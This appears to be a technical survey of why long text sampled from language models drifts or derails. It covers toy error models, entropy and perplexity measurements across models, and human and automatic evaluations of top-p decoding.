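The example that shows the bound can't be improved is also very artificial. Its model writes exactly like a person, except that at each of the T tokens it has a 1/T chance of switching to uniformly random tokens for the rest of the text. The model scores almost perfectly on human text, because the chance of switching adds only about 1 nat to its total loss over the whole text. But when it generates text, it switches in 63% of texts, and on average 37% of its tokens are random.

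This shows that a low log loss can't guarantee stable long text. But the result here is word salad, and top-p would prevent nearly all of it, because the first random word would usually be deep in the tail that top-p cuts off. This failure therefore doesn't explain why text sampled with top-p still drifts while staying fluent.

### Tokens seen only once

Cao and colleagues use a simpler model to predict whether more training data will help. It trains on m tokens drawn independently from a power law, in which the i-th most common token has a probability proportional to 1/i^α, so a larger α means a thinner tail. The model generates text by drawing tokens in proportion to how often they appeared in training. If it draws a token that appeared only once, all later tokens come from a distribution whose entropy is higher by a constant C.

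Let q be the chance of drawing such a token at any step. While qt is small, the chance that the text has derailed by step t is about qt, so the average entropy rises in a straight line:

Hₜ ≈ H₀ + qtC

Over a text of L tokens, the excess adds up to qC × L(L − 1)/2. This total grows quadratically, as at the upper end of Arora and colleagues' range, because in both cases a derailed text never recovers.

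The next step is to work out how q depends on m. A token typically turns up once in m draws if its probability is around 1/m. Under the power law, tokens reach that probability at a rank of around m^(1/α), and there are roughly that many of them. Each accounts for 1/m of the training data, so for some constant c,

q ≈ c × m^(1/α) × 1/m = c × m^(1/α − 1)

When α is close to 1, the exponent is close to zero. More data makes old rare tokens familiar but brings in new ones almost as fast.

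| α | Exponent | Fall in q with ten times the data | Data needed to cut q tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | −0.09 | 19% | 100 billion times as much |
| 1.25 | −0.20 | 37% | 100,000 times as much |
| 1.5 | −0.33 | 54% | 1,000 times as much |
| 2 | −0.50 | 68% | 100 times as much |

Cao and colleagues measured α at 0.918 for Wikipedia articles, 1.114 for stories and 1.5 for solutions to programming problems. Code should therefore improve with scale much faster than prose, and their measurements on real models broadly agree. The derivation assumes an unlimited vocabulary, over which a power law can sum to one only if α is above 1, so it doesn't cover the Wikipedia value. Putting 0.918 into the formula anyway gives an exponent of +0.09, which would mean that more data makes derailing more likely. A safer conclusion is only that scale should help very little with Wikipedia articles.

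The model can't literally describe current systems, which train on trillions of tokens with vocabularies of tens or hundreds of thousands, so hardly any token appears only once. In Cao and colleagues' simulations with a limited vocabulary, the formula worked only until the training set was about a third of the vocabulary's size. They suggest that the same logic applies to concepts, which would also follow a power law, so some would always appear only once in the training data. That is plausible, but they measured α on words and symbols, and concepts could have a different exponent.

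In the literal model, the tokens seen once are the least likely, so top-p removes all of them as long as q is no more than 1 − p. But a rare concept can be written in common words that top-p keeps.

### A text that derails and recovers

A toy example shows how much depends on recovery. Suppose that a text is always either on course or off course, and that an on-course text has a 0.2% chance of derailing at each token. These numbers are invented. The chance that a text of 1,000 tokens derails at least once is

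1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰ = 86%

How much of a long text ends up off course depends on whether it can recover. Suppose that at each token, an on-course text has a 0.2% chance of derailing and an off-course text has a 1% chance of recovering. On-course stretches then last 500 tokens on average and detours last 100, so in the long run one sixth of the tokens are off course. In general, if the chance of derailing is a and the chance of recovering is b, the long-run share is a / (a + b). Without recovery, b is zero and the share approaches 100% as the text gets longer.

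The table gives the chance that a text is off course at a given token:

| Token | No recovery | 1% chance of recovery per token | 10% chance of recovery per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18% | 12% | 2% |
| 500 | 63% | 17% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 86% | 17% | 2% |
| 5,000 | over 99.9% | 17% | 2% |

An average of 568 of the first 1,000 tokens are off course without recovery, compared with 153 when there is a 1% chance of recovery. Without recovery, going from 100 to 200 tokens almost quadruples the number of off-course tokens, from about 9 to 35, whereas with recovery, doubling the length of an already long text only doubles the number. In Arora and colleagues' limits, T² corresponds to the case without recovery and T to the case with it.

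### Must correctness fall as (1 − e)ⁿ?

The AI researcher Yann LeCun argues that models that write one token at a time are doomed. If each token has a probability e of taking an answer outside the set of correct answers, then an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, "assuming independence of errors", according to slides quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. With e = 1%, an answer of 100 tokens would be correct 37% of the time.

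Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that the chance of a text staying correct halves about every 70 tokens if e, the chance of an error at each token, is 1%, and about every 700 if e is 0.1%. Miranda writes that the algebra is right but assumes that e is constant, that errors are independent and that no error can be repaired. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, reports that LeCun called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

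However, the formula doesn't require errors to be independent. The chance of a text with no errors is the product, over all steps, of the chance of avoiding an error given that there have been none so far, so what happens after the first error doesn't affect it. The formula is therefore exact whenever the chance of an error at the next token of an error-free text is always e, even if one error makes others more likely.

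Dependence between errors does help in one way, by concentrating the same number of errors in fewer texts. Suppose that 1,000-token texts have two errors on average. About 14% of these texts have none if errors occur independently, compared with about 82% if they come in bursts of ten.

The argument also depends on what counts as correct. In the toy example, the chance of a flawless text, (1 − e)ⁿ, is only 14% at 1,000 tokens, and it falls towards zero as texts get longer, with or without recovery. Yet with a 1% chance of recovery, five sixths of the tokens are on course at any length. One uncorrected mistake can ruin a proof, but a report can contain a digression and still be useful.

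Miranda's alternative applies the same kind of two-state process as the toy example to systems with a verifier, a program that checks each step and lets the model try again. Miranda proposes testing whether this process or (1 − e)ⁿ better fits the success rates of real systems at different lengths. If the two-state process fits better, the important difference between systems is whether they have a verifier.

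A commenter on the forum post *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* disputes a related inference, that long outputs stop being coherent and true because they leave the training distribution. A text can be unlike anything in the training data and still make sense.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, object to giving every token the same error rate. They separate k key tokens, such as factual claims and changes of topic, from the rest, which grammar and nearby words largely determine:

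P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

They argue that e_non approaches zero as context builds up, so what matters is how k grows with length. Suppose that e_non is zero and e_key is 2%, an invented figure. The chance of a correct text would then be:

| Growth of key tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 9% of all tokens | 16% | about 1 in 80 million |
| Square root of length | 53% | 13% |
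| Natural logarithm of length | 87% | 83% |

If k stops growing altogether, so does the risk.

The evidence doesn't show which row is right. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a measurement that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context. If that share stays the same as text gets longer, real text belongs in the first row, where the decay is still exponential. They hypothesize that k grows more slowly, but acknowledge that nobody has yet measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark. A limit on k is most plausible for a task with a definite answer, which may depend on only a few decisions. In an open-ended story, each new character or event adds facts that later passages can contradict, so k probably keeps growing.

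### Can a model find its way back?

Foster and colleagues define the recoverability of a task as the largest loss that one bad action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If this loss stays below a constant μ, a learner that can ask the expert for corrections in the situations it reaches can keep its total regret proportional to μT. Text probably has a low μ, since a good writer who takes over a story with one absurd word can usually rescue it. But a model may not learn this skill, because ordinary training text contains few examples of people continuing from a model's mistakes.

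*Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) gives a reason to expect exposure bias to be limited anyway. Its example uses texts of two tokens, each equally likely to be A or B. Suppose a model begins with A 90% of the time, and predicts the second token badly after A but perfectly after B. Its average error is 0.2 when the first token comes from real text and 0.36 when the model writes it, which is a severe case of exposure bias. But training is unlikely to produce such a model. If it predicts better after B, its training data probably contained more texts that began with B, so it should also begin with B more often. A trained model should therefore predict well after the contexts it tends to write.

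Loops are an exception, because GPT-2 readily generates repetitive contexts that people rarely produce. Still, He and colleagues suggest that models have some ability to recover, which may stop errors from accumulating. In their tests, small models started with a scrambled opening, and their writing improved further into the text.

Unlike a scrambled opening, which is an obvious error, drift leaves a context that looks like ordinary writing. Arbuzov and colleagues expect that after a mistake on a key token, the following tokens will fit the mistake, making the continuation fluent but wrong. For example, once the whale report has mentioned petrels, more text about seabirds is a reasonable prediction, and the model is less likely to return to whales.

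Top-p may therefore affect both numbers in the toy example. It removes many of the conspicuous errors, which lowers the chance of derailing. But if the errors that remain are the plausible ones, the average chance of recovery could fall too. Suppose the chance of derailing drops from 0.2% to 0.05% per token and the chance of recovery from 1% to 0.25%. The text then derails a quarter as often, but each detour lasts 400 tokens on average instead of 100, so in the long run one sixth of the text is still off course.

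## Measurements of entropy and error as generated text grows

A model assigns a probability to every token it writes, so researchers can check whether generated text drifts in the ways these theories allow. If a model predicts worse in contexts it wrote itself, its entropy per step should usually rise as its text gets longer, while its log loss on human text stays level. Many of the measurements use full sampling, without top-p, so they test only the model and token-by-token generation.

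### Early results on GPT-2

Braverman and colleagues compared four models' perplexity on human text with the exponential of their entropy rate on their own text. For a calibrated model, the two numbers would be equal. All four models had too much entropy:

| Model | Training text | Perplexity on human text | Exponential of entropy rate on own text | Gap (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM (an older design) | Penn Treebank | 58.3 | 93.1 | 0.47 |
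| LSTM with convolutions | Google Billion Word | 29.8 | 49.4 | 0.51 |
| Transformer | Google Billion Word | 28.1 | 34.7 | 0.21 |
| GPT-2 | WebText | 23.7 | 61.2 | 0.95 |

On human text, GPT-2 was as uncertain as if it were choosing among about 24 equally likely tokens. On its own text, the number was 61. Its entropy on its own text started near the level for human text and climbed as it generated more.

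Top-p text had almost the same perplexity as human text (13.1 versus 12.4) in tests by Holtzman and colleagues, while text from full sampling had far higher perplexity. Top-k text with k = 40, a common setting at the time, had a perplexity of only 6.9, so it was much more predictable than human writing.

The close match between top-p and human text is weak evidence of coherence. Holtzman and colleagues tried many values of p, and a method with adjustable randomness will usually match the human average at some setting. A temperature between 0.9, which scored 10.3, and 1, which is full sampling, would also match it, as would top-k with k slightly below 640. Holtzman and colleagues found that these two methods had problems with coherence at such high settings.

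An average can also hide opposite faults. Suppose half of a passage is a loop with an average negative log probability of 0.5, and the other half is word salad that averages 4.5. The whole passage averages 2.5, a perplexity of 12.2, which is almost exactly the human figure.

A change of subject barely affects the average negative log probability per token, because one improbable word may be enough to introduce the new subject. If "Petrels" had a negative log probability of 6.5 in an 80-token passage that otherwise averaged 2.5, it would raise the passage's perplexity from 12.2 to 12.8. The sentences about seabirds that followed would be quite predictable.

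### Does the gap close in larger models?

Cao and colleagues repeated the measurement on 19 base models from four families: Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion parameters), Llama 3 (1 to 70 billion), Llama 2 (7 to 70 billion) and Pythia (0.4 to 12 billion). The models continued Wikipedia articles, short stories and solutions to programming problems, starting from 128 tokens of human text. For each dataset, each model generated 5,000 continuations of up to 1,024 tokens.

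Log loss on human text stayed flat or fell slightly from the start of a text to the end. The entropy of the models' own text was much higher and kept rising. It rose about as fast in large models as in small ones for articles and stories, but more slowly in the larger models for code.

Cao and colleagues summarised the effect of model size by fitting a power law, in which the gap between entropy and log loss is proportional to the number of parameters raised to some exponent. An exponent of zero would mean that size makes no difference to the gap.

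| Model families | Exponent for prose | Change with ten times the parameters | Exponent for code | Change with ten times the parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 and Pythia | about 0 | none | about −0.2 | −37% |
| Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 | about −0.13 | −26% | about −0.35 | −55% |

The newer families' exponent for prose, −0.13, is small but not negligible. The largest Qwen2.5 model has 144 times as many parameters as the smallest, and at that exponent the increase would cut the gap roughly in half. For code, it would cut the gap by more than 80%. Cao and colleagues suspect that the newer families do better because their developers added a late stage of training on cleaner, less varied text, but they couldn't check this because only Pythia's developers published their training details. The newest of these models came out in 2024, so the trend may have changed since.

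The models wrote with full sampling, so top-p can't have caused this rise in entropy. The rise could come from a minority of texts collapsing, without drift in the rest. Cao and colleagues sorted excerpts from one model's Wikipedia continuations into 32 groups by entropy and printed a few. The excerpts with the highest entropy are gibberish, including a string of stray symbols and a drinks menu with "autoimmune syrups". If 90% of texts stayed at 2.5 nats per token while 10% collapsed to 7.5, the average would rise to 3.0. Top-p would prevent many of these collapses, so the gap under full sampling may overstate the problem that remains with top-p.

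Lowering the temperature also closed the gap but raised the log loss on human text. The temperature that matched entropy to log loss was similar for small and large models. Cao and colleagues suggest that the slow scaling is one reason people still truncate about as much with large models as with small ones.

### Top-p settings and the trend over 900 tokens

Few researchers have measured how top-p text changes as it grows. Basu, Ramachandran and colleagues did so in *Mirostat* (2020), using the smallest GPT-2 (117 million parameters). For each setting, they generated ten 900-token texts from the same prompt and averaged their perplexity at various points.

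With a low p, perplexity fell as the text grew and began to repeat itself, a pattern called the boredom trap. Perplexity rose with a high p and the text became incoherent, which is called the confusion trap. At moderate values of p, perplexity levelled off, as it did in the human continuation of the same prompt. Top-p can therefore keep perplexity steady over a fairly long text if p is well chosen. This evidence is thin because it comes from one prompt and one very small model, and the sample text for the confusion trap uses p = 1, which is full sampling.

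The same p can also produce texts that differ in surprise and repetition. Basu and colleagues measure surprise in bits, as the negative base-2 log of a token's probability, so each extra bit halves the probability. Two texts generated from the same prompt with p = 0.4 averaged 1.47 and 1.89 bits per token. The first kept repeating a single sentence about a cipher, while the second repeated itself less.

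Basu and colleagues therefore built a sampler, also called Mirostat, that controls the average directly. The user sets a target, such as 3 bits per token. Mirostat assumes that the probabilities fall off down the ranking as a power law, estimates the exponent s at each step, and uses it to choose k for top-k sampling:

k = (ε × 2^μ / (1 − N^−ε))^(1/s), where ε = s − 1

N is the size of the vocabulary, and μ is a limit that starts at twice the target. After each draw, Mirostat compares the token's surprise with the target and adjusts μ to correct the difference. With s = 1.1, N = 50,000 and a target of 3 bits, μ starts at 6 and k is about 8. If the sampler draws a token with 5 bits of surprise, the error is 2 bits, and subtracting all of it lowers μ to 4 and k to about 2 for the next token. A token with 1 bit of surprise would have raised μ to 8 and k to about 28.

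In the 900-token test, Mirostat reached its target within a few tokens and stayed there. But a steady average doesn't guarantee good text. At a target of 1.8 bits, Mirostat's sample of about 200 tokens contains three sentences that begin "The project was to be conducted by".

Basu and colleagues also asked 43 people to rate 300-token texts averaging 2.5, 3, 4 or 5 bits per token. Texts at 3 bits (a perplexity of 8) scored best for fluency, coherence and overall quality, and top-p and Mirostat scored about the same when their averages were equal. In one of the paper's examples, the human continuation averaged 5.3 bits, a perplexity of 39. If that example is typical, people preferred generated text that was far more predictable than human writing, which is another reason to doubt that matching human perplexity is the right goal.

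### Recovery from a damaged context

Rising entropy suggests that a model's own text makes its later predictions worse. Tianxing He and colleagues tested this with a transformer trained on Wikipedia articles. They gave it 20 tokens from a real article, followed by 20 to 60 more from either the same article or the model itself. The model then wrote another 20 tokens, and the researchers scored these with automatic measures such as BLEU, which counts the short word sequences a text shares with reference texts.

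If errors accumulate, the model should do worse after its own text, and the loss should grow as that text gets longer. The loss was only about 1% or less, and it didn't clearly grow. Damaged contexts did more harm:

| Context before the scored text | Loss in BLEU score |
|---|---|
| The model's own text, 20 to 60 tokens | under 1% |
| Human text with the words shuffled, 20 tokens | 6% |
| Human text with the words shuffled, 60 tokens | 10% |
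| Human text with 30% of tokens replaced at random | about 10% |

The loss from a shuffled context shrank as the model wrote on, which He and colleagues call self-recovery.

Crowd workers also rated the continuations from 0 to 5. After 60 tokens of context, average quality was 3.61 with human-written context and 3.59 with model-written context. The scores for consistency with the context were 3.93 and 3.80, a gap of 0.13, compared with 0.12 after 20 tokens. Some of this gap reflects the context itself, since it is harder to be consistent with a worse text.

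These results are evidence against a rapid build-up of errors, but they are less informative about drift, because even the longest contexts had only about 100 tokens and BLEU mostly rewards local fluency. The printed samples suggest that a model can recover fluency without recovering a subject. After 120 random words, the model wrote an almost grammatical sentence about a politician who died of "mild cancer of the left foot". After a shuffled passage about the air force officer Frank Headlam, it returned to Headlam's career, but his name was still in the context.

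### Measuring errors against a substitute for the human writer

Arora and colleagues found much larger effects. Their regret measure compares a model's next-token distribution with that of human writing, but nobody can observe the human distribution in a context that no human wrote. As a substitute, or oracle, they used a GPT-2 model trained further on Wikipedia articles. They tested the smallest GPT-2 without that further training.

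They first measured the average KL divergence between the two models in real Wikipedia contexts. Then they had the tested model continue 20,000 prompts of 50 tokens, up to a total of 512 tokens, and measured the divergence again in the contexts it had created. With ε for the average in real contexts and R for the total over the l tokens of generated text, the excess accumulated error is

(R − lε) / (lε) × 100%

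A score of 39% means the two models' predictions differed 39% more per token in generated contexts than in human-written ones. The excess grew roughly in proportion to length, which Arora and colleagues take as evidence that errors build on each other.

| Decoding rule | Excess accumulated error | Repetition of four-token sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1.2 | 25% | 16% |
| Top-k, k = 100 | 35% | 17% |
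| Full sampling | 39% | 19% |
| Top-p, p = 0.94 | 49% | 22% |
| Greedy decoding | 61% | 90% |
| Beam search, width 5 | 70% | 81% |

Top-p does worse than full sampling on this measure, although it did far better in Holtzman and colleagues' evaluation, which included human judgements. One reason is that the decoding rule affects the measure only through the contexts it creates. In each context, the calculation uses the tested model's full distribution, including the tail, so excluding bad tokens does not directly improve top-p's score.

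The measure also seems to give better scores to disordered text. Its ranking is almost the same as the ranking by repetition, and the best score went to a temperature of 1.2, which makes improbable tokens more likely than full sampling does. This is plausibly because both models spread their probability widely in a disordered context, so their predictions differ little, whereas in a repetitive context GPT-2 gives another repetition a high probability and the oracle may not. Arora and colleagues didn't test this. They describe the text sampled at that temperature as the most coherent, but their sample has General Grant arrested at the "Battle of Camp Amish" and places Fort Laramie in Mississippi.

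Some of the excess may reflect a change in style rather than error. GPT-2 was trained on web pages, so its continuations may gradually stop resembling Wikipedia, while the oracle still assigns higher probability to Wikipedia's style. He and colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment by training a small model on text generated by a larger one, which then served as the oracle. The small model diverged from the oracle at most 3% more in contexts it had generated than in contexts the oracle had generated. That experiment used much shorter texts and a different measure of divergence, so it doesn't settle which figure is more accurate.

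Arora and colleagues' results show why a low perplexity on human text is not enough. Across text lengths, log perplexity had a correlation of 0.9997 with the error per token in human contexts, but only 0.40 with the error per token in generated ones.

### Human words that truncation rules out

Truncation also prevents a model from writing some words that people would use. Garcés Arias and colleagues found that the share of human tokens outside the candidate set varies with the rule and the type of text:

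| Rule | Fiction | News | Wikipedia | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 10 | 18.1% | 15.7% | 20.4% | 18.1% |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 8.0% | 6.5% | 9.9% | 8.1% |
| Top-p, p = 0.6 | 28.1% | 28.5% | 29.6% | 28.7% |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 7.4% | 8.7% | 7.9% | 8.0% |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 3.5% | 4.5% | 3.7% | 3.9% |

At p = 0.9, top-p sampling would exclude about 20 of the tokens in a 250-token human passage. Most human choices are very predictable, and the median token ranked first or second in the model's probability ranking. But the mean rank was between 50 and 155, because people occasionally choose a token from far down the ranking.

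Unfamiliar text doesn't seem to be a special case. A news passage from January 2026, written after all the models' training data, had 24.6% of its tokens excluded at k = 10 under GPT2-XL and 14.8% under Qwen2-7B. The average for news was 15.7%.

The share of human tokens a rule excludes depends on the rule as well as on how many tokens it keeps. Epsilon-sampling keeps every token above a fixed probability. In a second analysis, which gave slightly higher exclusion rates for top-p, epsilon-sampling with a minimum of 0.0003 excluded 4.2% of human tokens and kept 91 candidates on average. Top-p with p = 0.9 kept nearly as many, 86, but excluded 8.8%. A fixed minimum lets in more tokens where the distribution is flat, which is where writers have the most freedom.

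Content words are overrepresented among the excluded tokens, so top-p might push a text towards more generic subjects. But Garcés Arias and colleagues caution that exclusion rates measure what a sampler can reach, not how good its text is. When top-p rules out the writer's word, it may still allow a good synonym. The researchers also measured every exclusion after human-written context, in passages of at most 256 tokens, so the rates don't show whether the effect grows as a model continues its own text.

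### Incoherent text with ordinary entropy

All of these measures can miss a contradiction. Cao and colleagues describe the excerpts from the middle of their entropy range as high quality. One excerpt, about a game show, says the show debuted on August 13, 2014, and then that a showcase took place "the following evening on August 19". A reader could not detect this mistake from the excerpt's entropy, which was 2.57 nats per token.

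Very predictable text can be wrong too. In the second of Basu and colleagues' samples with p = 0.4, the mathematician Claude Shannon travels to Moscow in 1943 to meet the director of the NSA, an American agency founded in 1952. Perplexity measures how probable the tokens are under the model, so it can't identify a false or contradictory statement to which the model assigns high probability.

Steady entropy doesn't imply coherence. A model that picks every word according to its overall frequency in English, ignoring the context, would write incoherent text from beginning to end. Yet Braverman and colleagues point out that its entropy wouldn't grow with length, and He and colleagues note that it would have no exposure bias.

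## What readers find wrong, and whether automatic scores agree

Readers can notice a contradiction that barely changes entropy or perplexity. The main studies in which people judged top-p text appeared between 2019 and 2021 and used GPT-2 or GPT-3, so their error rates are out of date. The studies still show which faults depend on the sampling settings, and they let us check the automatic scores that researchers often use in place of readers.

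### Ratings of whole passages

Holtzman and colleagues generated 200 passages with each decoding rule and had 20 people rate how typical each passage was. They then used a classifier to predict whether a person or the model wrote each passage, based on its typicality rating and its probability under the model. The score, HUSE (Human Unified with Statistical Evaluation), approaches 1 when the classifier does no better than chance. Top-p with p = 0.95 scored 0.97, compared with 0.67 for sampling from the full distribution. Top-k scored 0.94 with k = 640 but 0.19 with k = 40.

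People favoured truncated text, but it at first scored almost zero because truncation gives most human passages a probability of zero. Holtzman and colleagues therefore mixed in 10% of the full distribution when they generated text for this test. With p = 0.95, that adds at most one tail token to a 200-token passage on average (200 × 0.1 × 0.05), so the readers saw nearly normal top-p text. A bigger limitation is that they judged typicality, and a passage that changes from whales to petrels can still look like a typical web page. The high score is therefore weak evidence of coherence.

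*Decoding Methods for Neural Narrative Generation* reports separate ratings for coherence. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium on story openings of up to 256 tokens from a Reddit writing forum. They generated a story for each of 100 prompts at seven values of p, from greedy decoding (p = 0) to full sampling (p = 1). Five crowd workers rated each of the 700 stories from 1 to 4.

Stories at p = 0.7 had the best average ratings for coherence, fluency and relevance to the prompt, while stories at p = 0.9 had the best for interest. The differences between these two settings were small, but the drop in coherence from 0.7 to 0.9 was statistically significant. Fluency did not change significantly between 0.7 and 0.95.

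The raters agreed only slightly more than they would have by chance. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.10 and 0.13. A single rating is therefore unreliable, but an average over 500 ratings per setting can still be informative.

The researchers' own reading matched the averages. Stories at p = 0.7 were the most consistently good. Those at p = 0.9 and above varied in quality, and high-p stories often had no single plot. At 0.3 or below the text degenerated, and one story at p = 0.3 consists of three sentences, all beginning "I was nervous". Even with p between 0.7 and 0.95, the candidate set often held only one token, so the choice of p directly affected only the other steps, where the model was less certain.

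### Errors marked word by word

Dou and colleagues had crowd workers mark errors using ten categories, which show what went wrong in a text more clearly than a coherence rating of 2 out of 4. The workers also rated the severity of each error and explained the problem. They first completed paid training and had to score at least 90% on a test. Ten workers read each paragraph, and in total they marked nearly 42,000 stretches of text across about 1,300 paragraphs.

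The models continued the first sentence of a news article from January 2020. For the main comparison, all of them used top-p with p = 0.96 and a temperature of 1. The models were GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters), GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion), Grover (the same size as GPT-2 XL but trained on news) and GPT-3 (175 billion). The workers also read the real articles without knowing which texts were human. The ten error types followed four patterns:

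| Pattern | Error types |
|---|---|
| Fell with larger models or training on news | Encyclopedic, Commonsense, Incoherent |
| Stopped improving before GPT-3 | Off-Prompt, Bad Math, Grammar and Usage |
| Rose in medium or large models, lower in human text | Self-Contradiction, Redundant |
| Most common in human text | Needs Google, Technical Jargon |

The last two types aren't errors. They mark claims that a reader would have to look up and terms that need expert knowledge.

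Off-Prompt was also the most common actual error in GPT-3's text. In a typical sample of 50 paragraphs, the workers marked 167 stretches as Off-Prompt and 61 as Self-Contradiction, together over a third of all errors. GPT-3 had more than 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2 XL, so size alone did little to keep a paragraph on its subject. Some Off-Prompt marks concern the form of the text rather than its topic. For example, after a prompt that asked whether the reader preferred fresh air to a ringing office, GPT-3 added more questions about work instead of starting the article.

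Dou and colleagues also varied GPT-3's settings, with and without a frequency penalty, which discourages the model from reusing tokens. It changes the raw score of each token:

new score = old score − α × (number of times the token has already appeared)

With α = 1, the full penalty in this study, a token that has appeared three times loses 3 points. This divides its odds against an unused token by e³, or about 20. The table shows the average number of stretches that one worker marked in one paragraph, calculated from the published totals:

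| GPT-3 setting | No penalty | Full penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| p = 0.4, temperature 1 | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| p = 0.7, temperature 1 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| p = 0.9, temperature 1 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| p = 0.96, temperature 1 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| p = 0.96, temperature 0.7 | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| p = 0.96, temperature 0.4 | 3.5 | 2.6 |

Human text averaged 2.9, but these totals include jargon and claims a reader would need to look up, so they aren't error rates. Dou and colleagues left both out and measured the share of each paragraph that errors covered. By that measure, the penalty reduced errors at every setting.

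Without the penalty, Off-Prompt errors increased with p and temperature, while Redundant errors decreased. More randomness reduced errors overall because it prevented so much repetition. With the penalty, the least random settings had the fewest errors. This suggests that much of the benefit of sampling in these paragraphs came from breaking up repetition. When the penalty did that instead, a higher p mainly added errors.

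Text generated by greedy decoding with the penalty appeared to have as few errors as human text. One of the researchers checked 160 of the marked errors by hand, half from GPT-3's text and half from the human text. The team estimated that 48% of the errors marked in GPT-3's text were real, compared with 9% in the human text. Since the workers had marked similar numbers in both, GPT-3 probably made about five times as many real errors.

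The result may not hold for longer text either, because the penalty grows each time a word is used. The word "the" might appear eight times in a paragraph, which divides its odds by about 3,000. After several pages, the model could hardly use it.

Workers also overlooked many errors. Dou and colleagues compared each worker with the other nine and found that the average worker had marked only 31% of the tokens the others labelled Off-Prompt and 9% of those they labelled Self-Contradiction. To spot a contradiction, a reader has to remember the earlier statement, which gets harder as a text grows. Dou and colleagues limited the paragraphs to 80 to 145 tokens, partly because crowd workers find it difficult to judge several paragraphs. The study therefore can't show how often a text contradicts something from several pages earlier.

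### Where a biography turns false

*Know When To Stop* (Spataru, Hambro and colleagues, 2024) examined the order of true and false claims in somewhat longer text. Llama 2-70B wrote Wikipedia-style biographies of 500 people, with p = 0.9 and a temperature of 0.6. The biographies averaged 255 tokens. A second model split each one into claims, and an automatic check against Wikipedia found that only 45% of the claims were true.

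To measure whether the false facts came later, Spataru and colleagues tried every way of splitting a biography into an earlier and a later part. For a split after the first k facts,

SD(k) = ½ × (share of the first k facts that are true + share of the remaining facts that are false)

The semantic drift score is the highest value of SD(k), and the drift point is the split that produces it. A biography whose true facts all come before its false ones scores 1. The average was 0.78, and the other models tested, including GPT-4, scored between 0.76 and 0.79.

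That average is less impressive than it looks, because the score uses the best split. Suppose a biography has 45 facts, of which 20 are true. If the first is true and the rest are in random order, splitting after the first fact already gives ½ × (1 + 25/44), or 0.78. Many models can get an early fact right, such as a person's occupation, before they make errors.

Further checks by Spataru and colleagues provide stronger evidence. Even when each part had to contain at least three facts, 45% of the biographies scored above 0.75. They also shuffled the facts in each high-scoring biography 1,000 times, and on average fewer than 2% of the shuffled versions scored as high as the original. So a substantial minority of the biographies went from mostly true to mostly false.

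Top-p doesn't seem to be the cause, since greedy decoding produced similar drift scores and more repetition. Model size made little difference to the order either, although larger Llama 2 models got more facts right. A simpler explanation is that biographies usually move from well-known facts to obscure ones, and the model may keep writing after it runs out of facts it can reproduce accurately. One biography of the actor Matthew Perry begins well, then describes him as a fraternity member, using words that also appear on his father's Wikipedia page.

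Agreement between several biographies of the same person was a better guide to which sentences were true than the model's own entropy, which was a poor one. Spataru and colleagues used this agreement to decide when the model should stop writing. They generated three more biographies, compared each sentence with the closest match in each, and stopped when the mismatch was more than 50% higher than for the first sentence. A simpler method stopped as soon as the end marker was among the model's five or ten most likely tokens.

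| Method | Facts per biography | Share that are true | True facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No early stopping | 44 | 45% | 100% |
| Stop at the actual drift point | 10 | 82% | 42% |
| Stop when the end marker is in the top 5 | 14 | 58% | 43% |
| Stop when the end marker is in the top 10 | 5 | 70% | 19% |
| Stop when agreement falls | 13 | 68% | 46% |

Nobody can use the actual drift point in practice because finding it requires knowing which facts are true. The agreement method improved accuracy by 23 percentage points but lost more than half of the true facts and needed about eight times as much computation. It suits medical advice better than fiction. Letting the model look up answers while it wrote gave almost no improvement, largely because it didn't handle errors in those answers.

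### Scores from word counts and probabilities

Reader studies are slow and expensive, so most experiments on decoding report automatic scores. One of the simplest is n-gram diversity, where an n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens. *Towards Better Open-Ended Text Generation* (2024) defines it as the product of three fractions:

diversity = (unique 2-grams / all 2-grams) × (unique 3-grams / all 3-grams) × (unique 4-grams / all 4-grams)

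If each word counts as one token, "the whale swam and the whale swam" has six 2-grams, of which four are different. The fractions for 3-grams and 4-grams are 4/5 and 4/4, and multiplying all three gives a diversity of 0.53. The score detects loops well, but a passage made of one sentence from each of twenty unrelated articles would score close to 1. In the story study, a similar measure had a rank correlation of 0.75 with interest across the values of p, which was not statistically significant. Its correlation with each of the other ratings, including coherence, was at most 0.5.

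A second formula in *Towards Better Open-Ended Text Generation* actually has the name "coherence". It is the average log probability that a separate language model gives to the n tokens of a continuation:

coherence = (1/n) × Σ log P(xᵢ | prompt, x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

The coherence score is the negative logarithm of perplexity, so more predictable text scores higher. When Holtzman and colleagues had GPT-2 Large score its own output, greedy text had a perplexity of 1.50, which corresponds to a coherence score of −0.41. Human text would score −2.52, so greedy text would score much higher despite its loops. A continuation that just repeats the prompt would also score well.

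Less predictable text can be more coherent. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) compares stories that people and recent models wrote for the same sequences of film images. The human stories scored highest on a combination of five coherence measures. The results also suggest that human stories are less predictable than the models' stories.

### Embeddings and MAUVE

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, produced by a model so that similar texts get similar lists. To check whether a continuation stays on topic, researchers can compare its embedding b with the prompt's embedding a by their cosine similarity:

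similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

An exact copy of the prompt gets the maximum score of 1. A legitimate new plot development can lower the score, while a contradiction that uses the same vocabulary may hardly change it.

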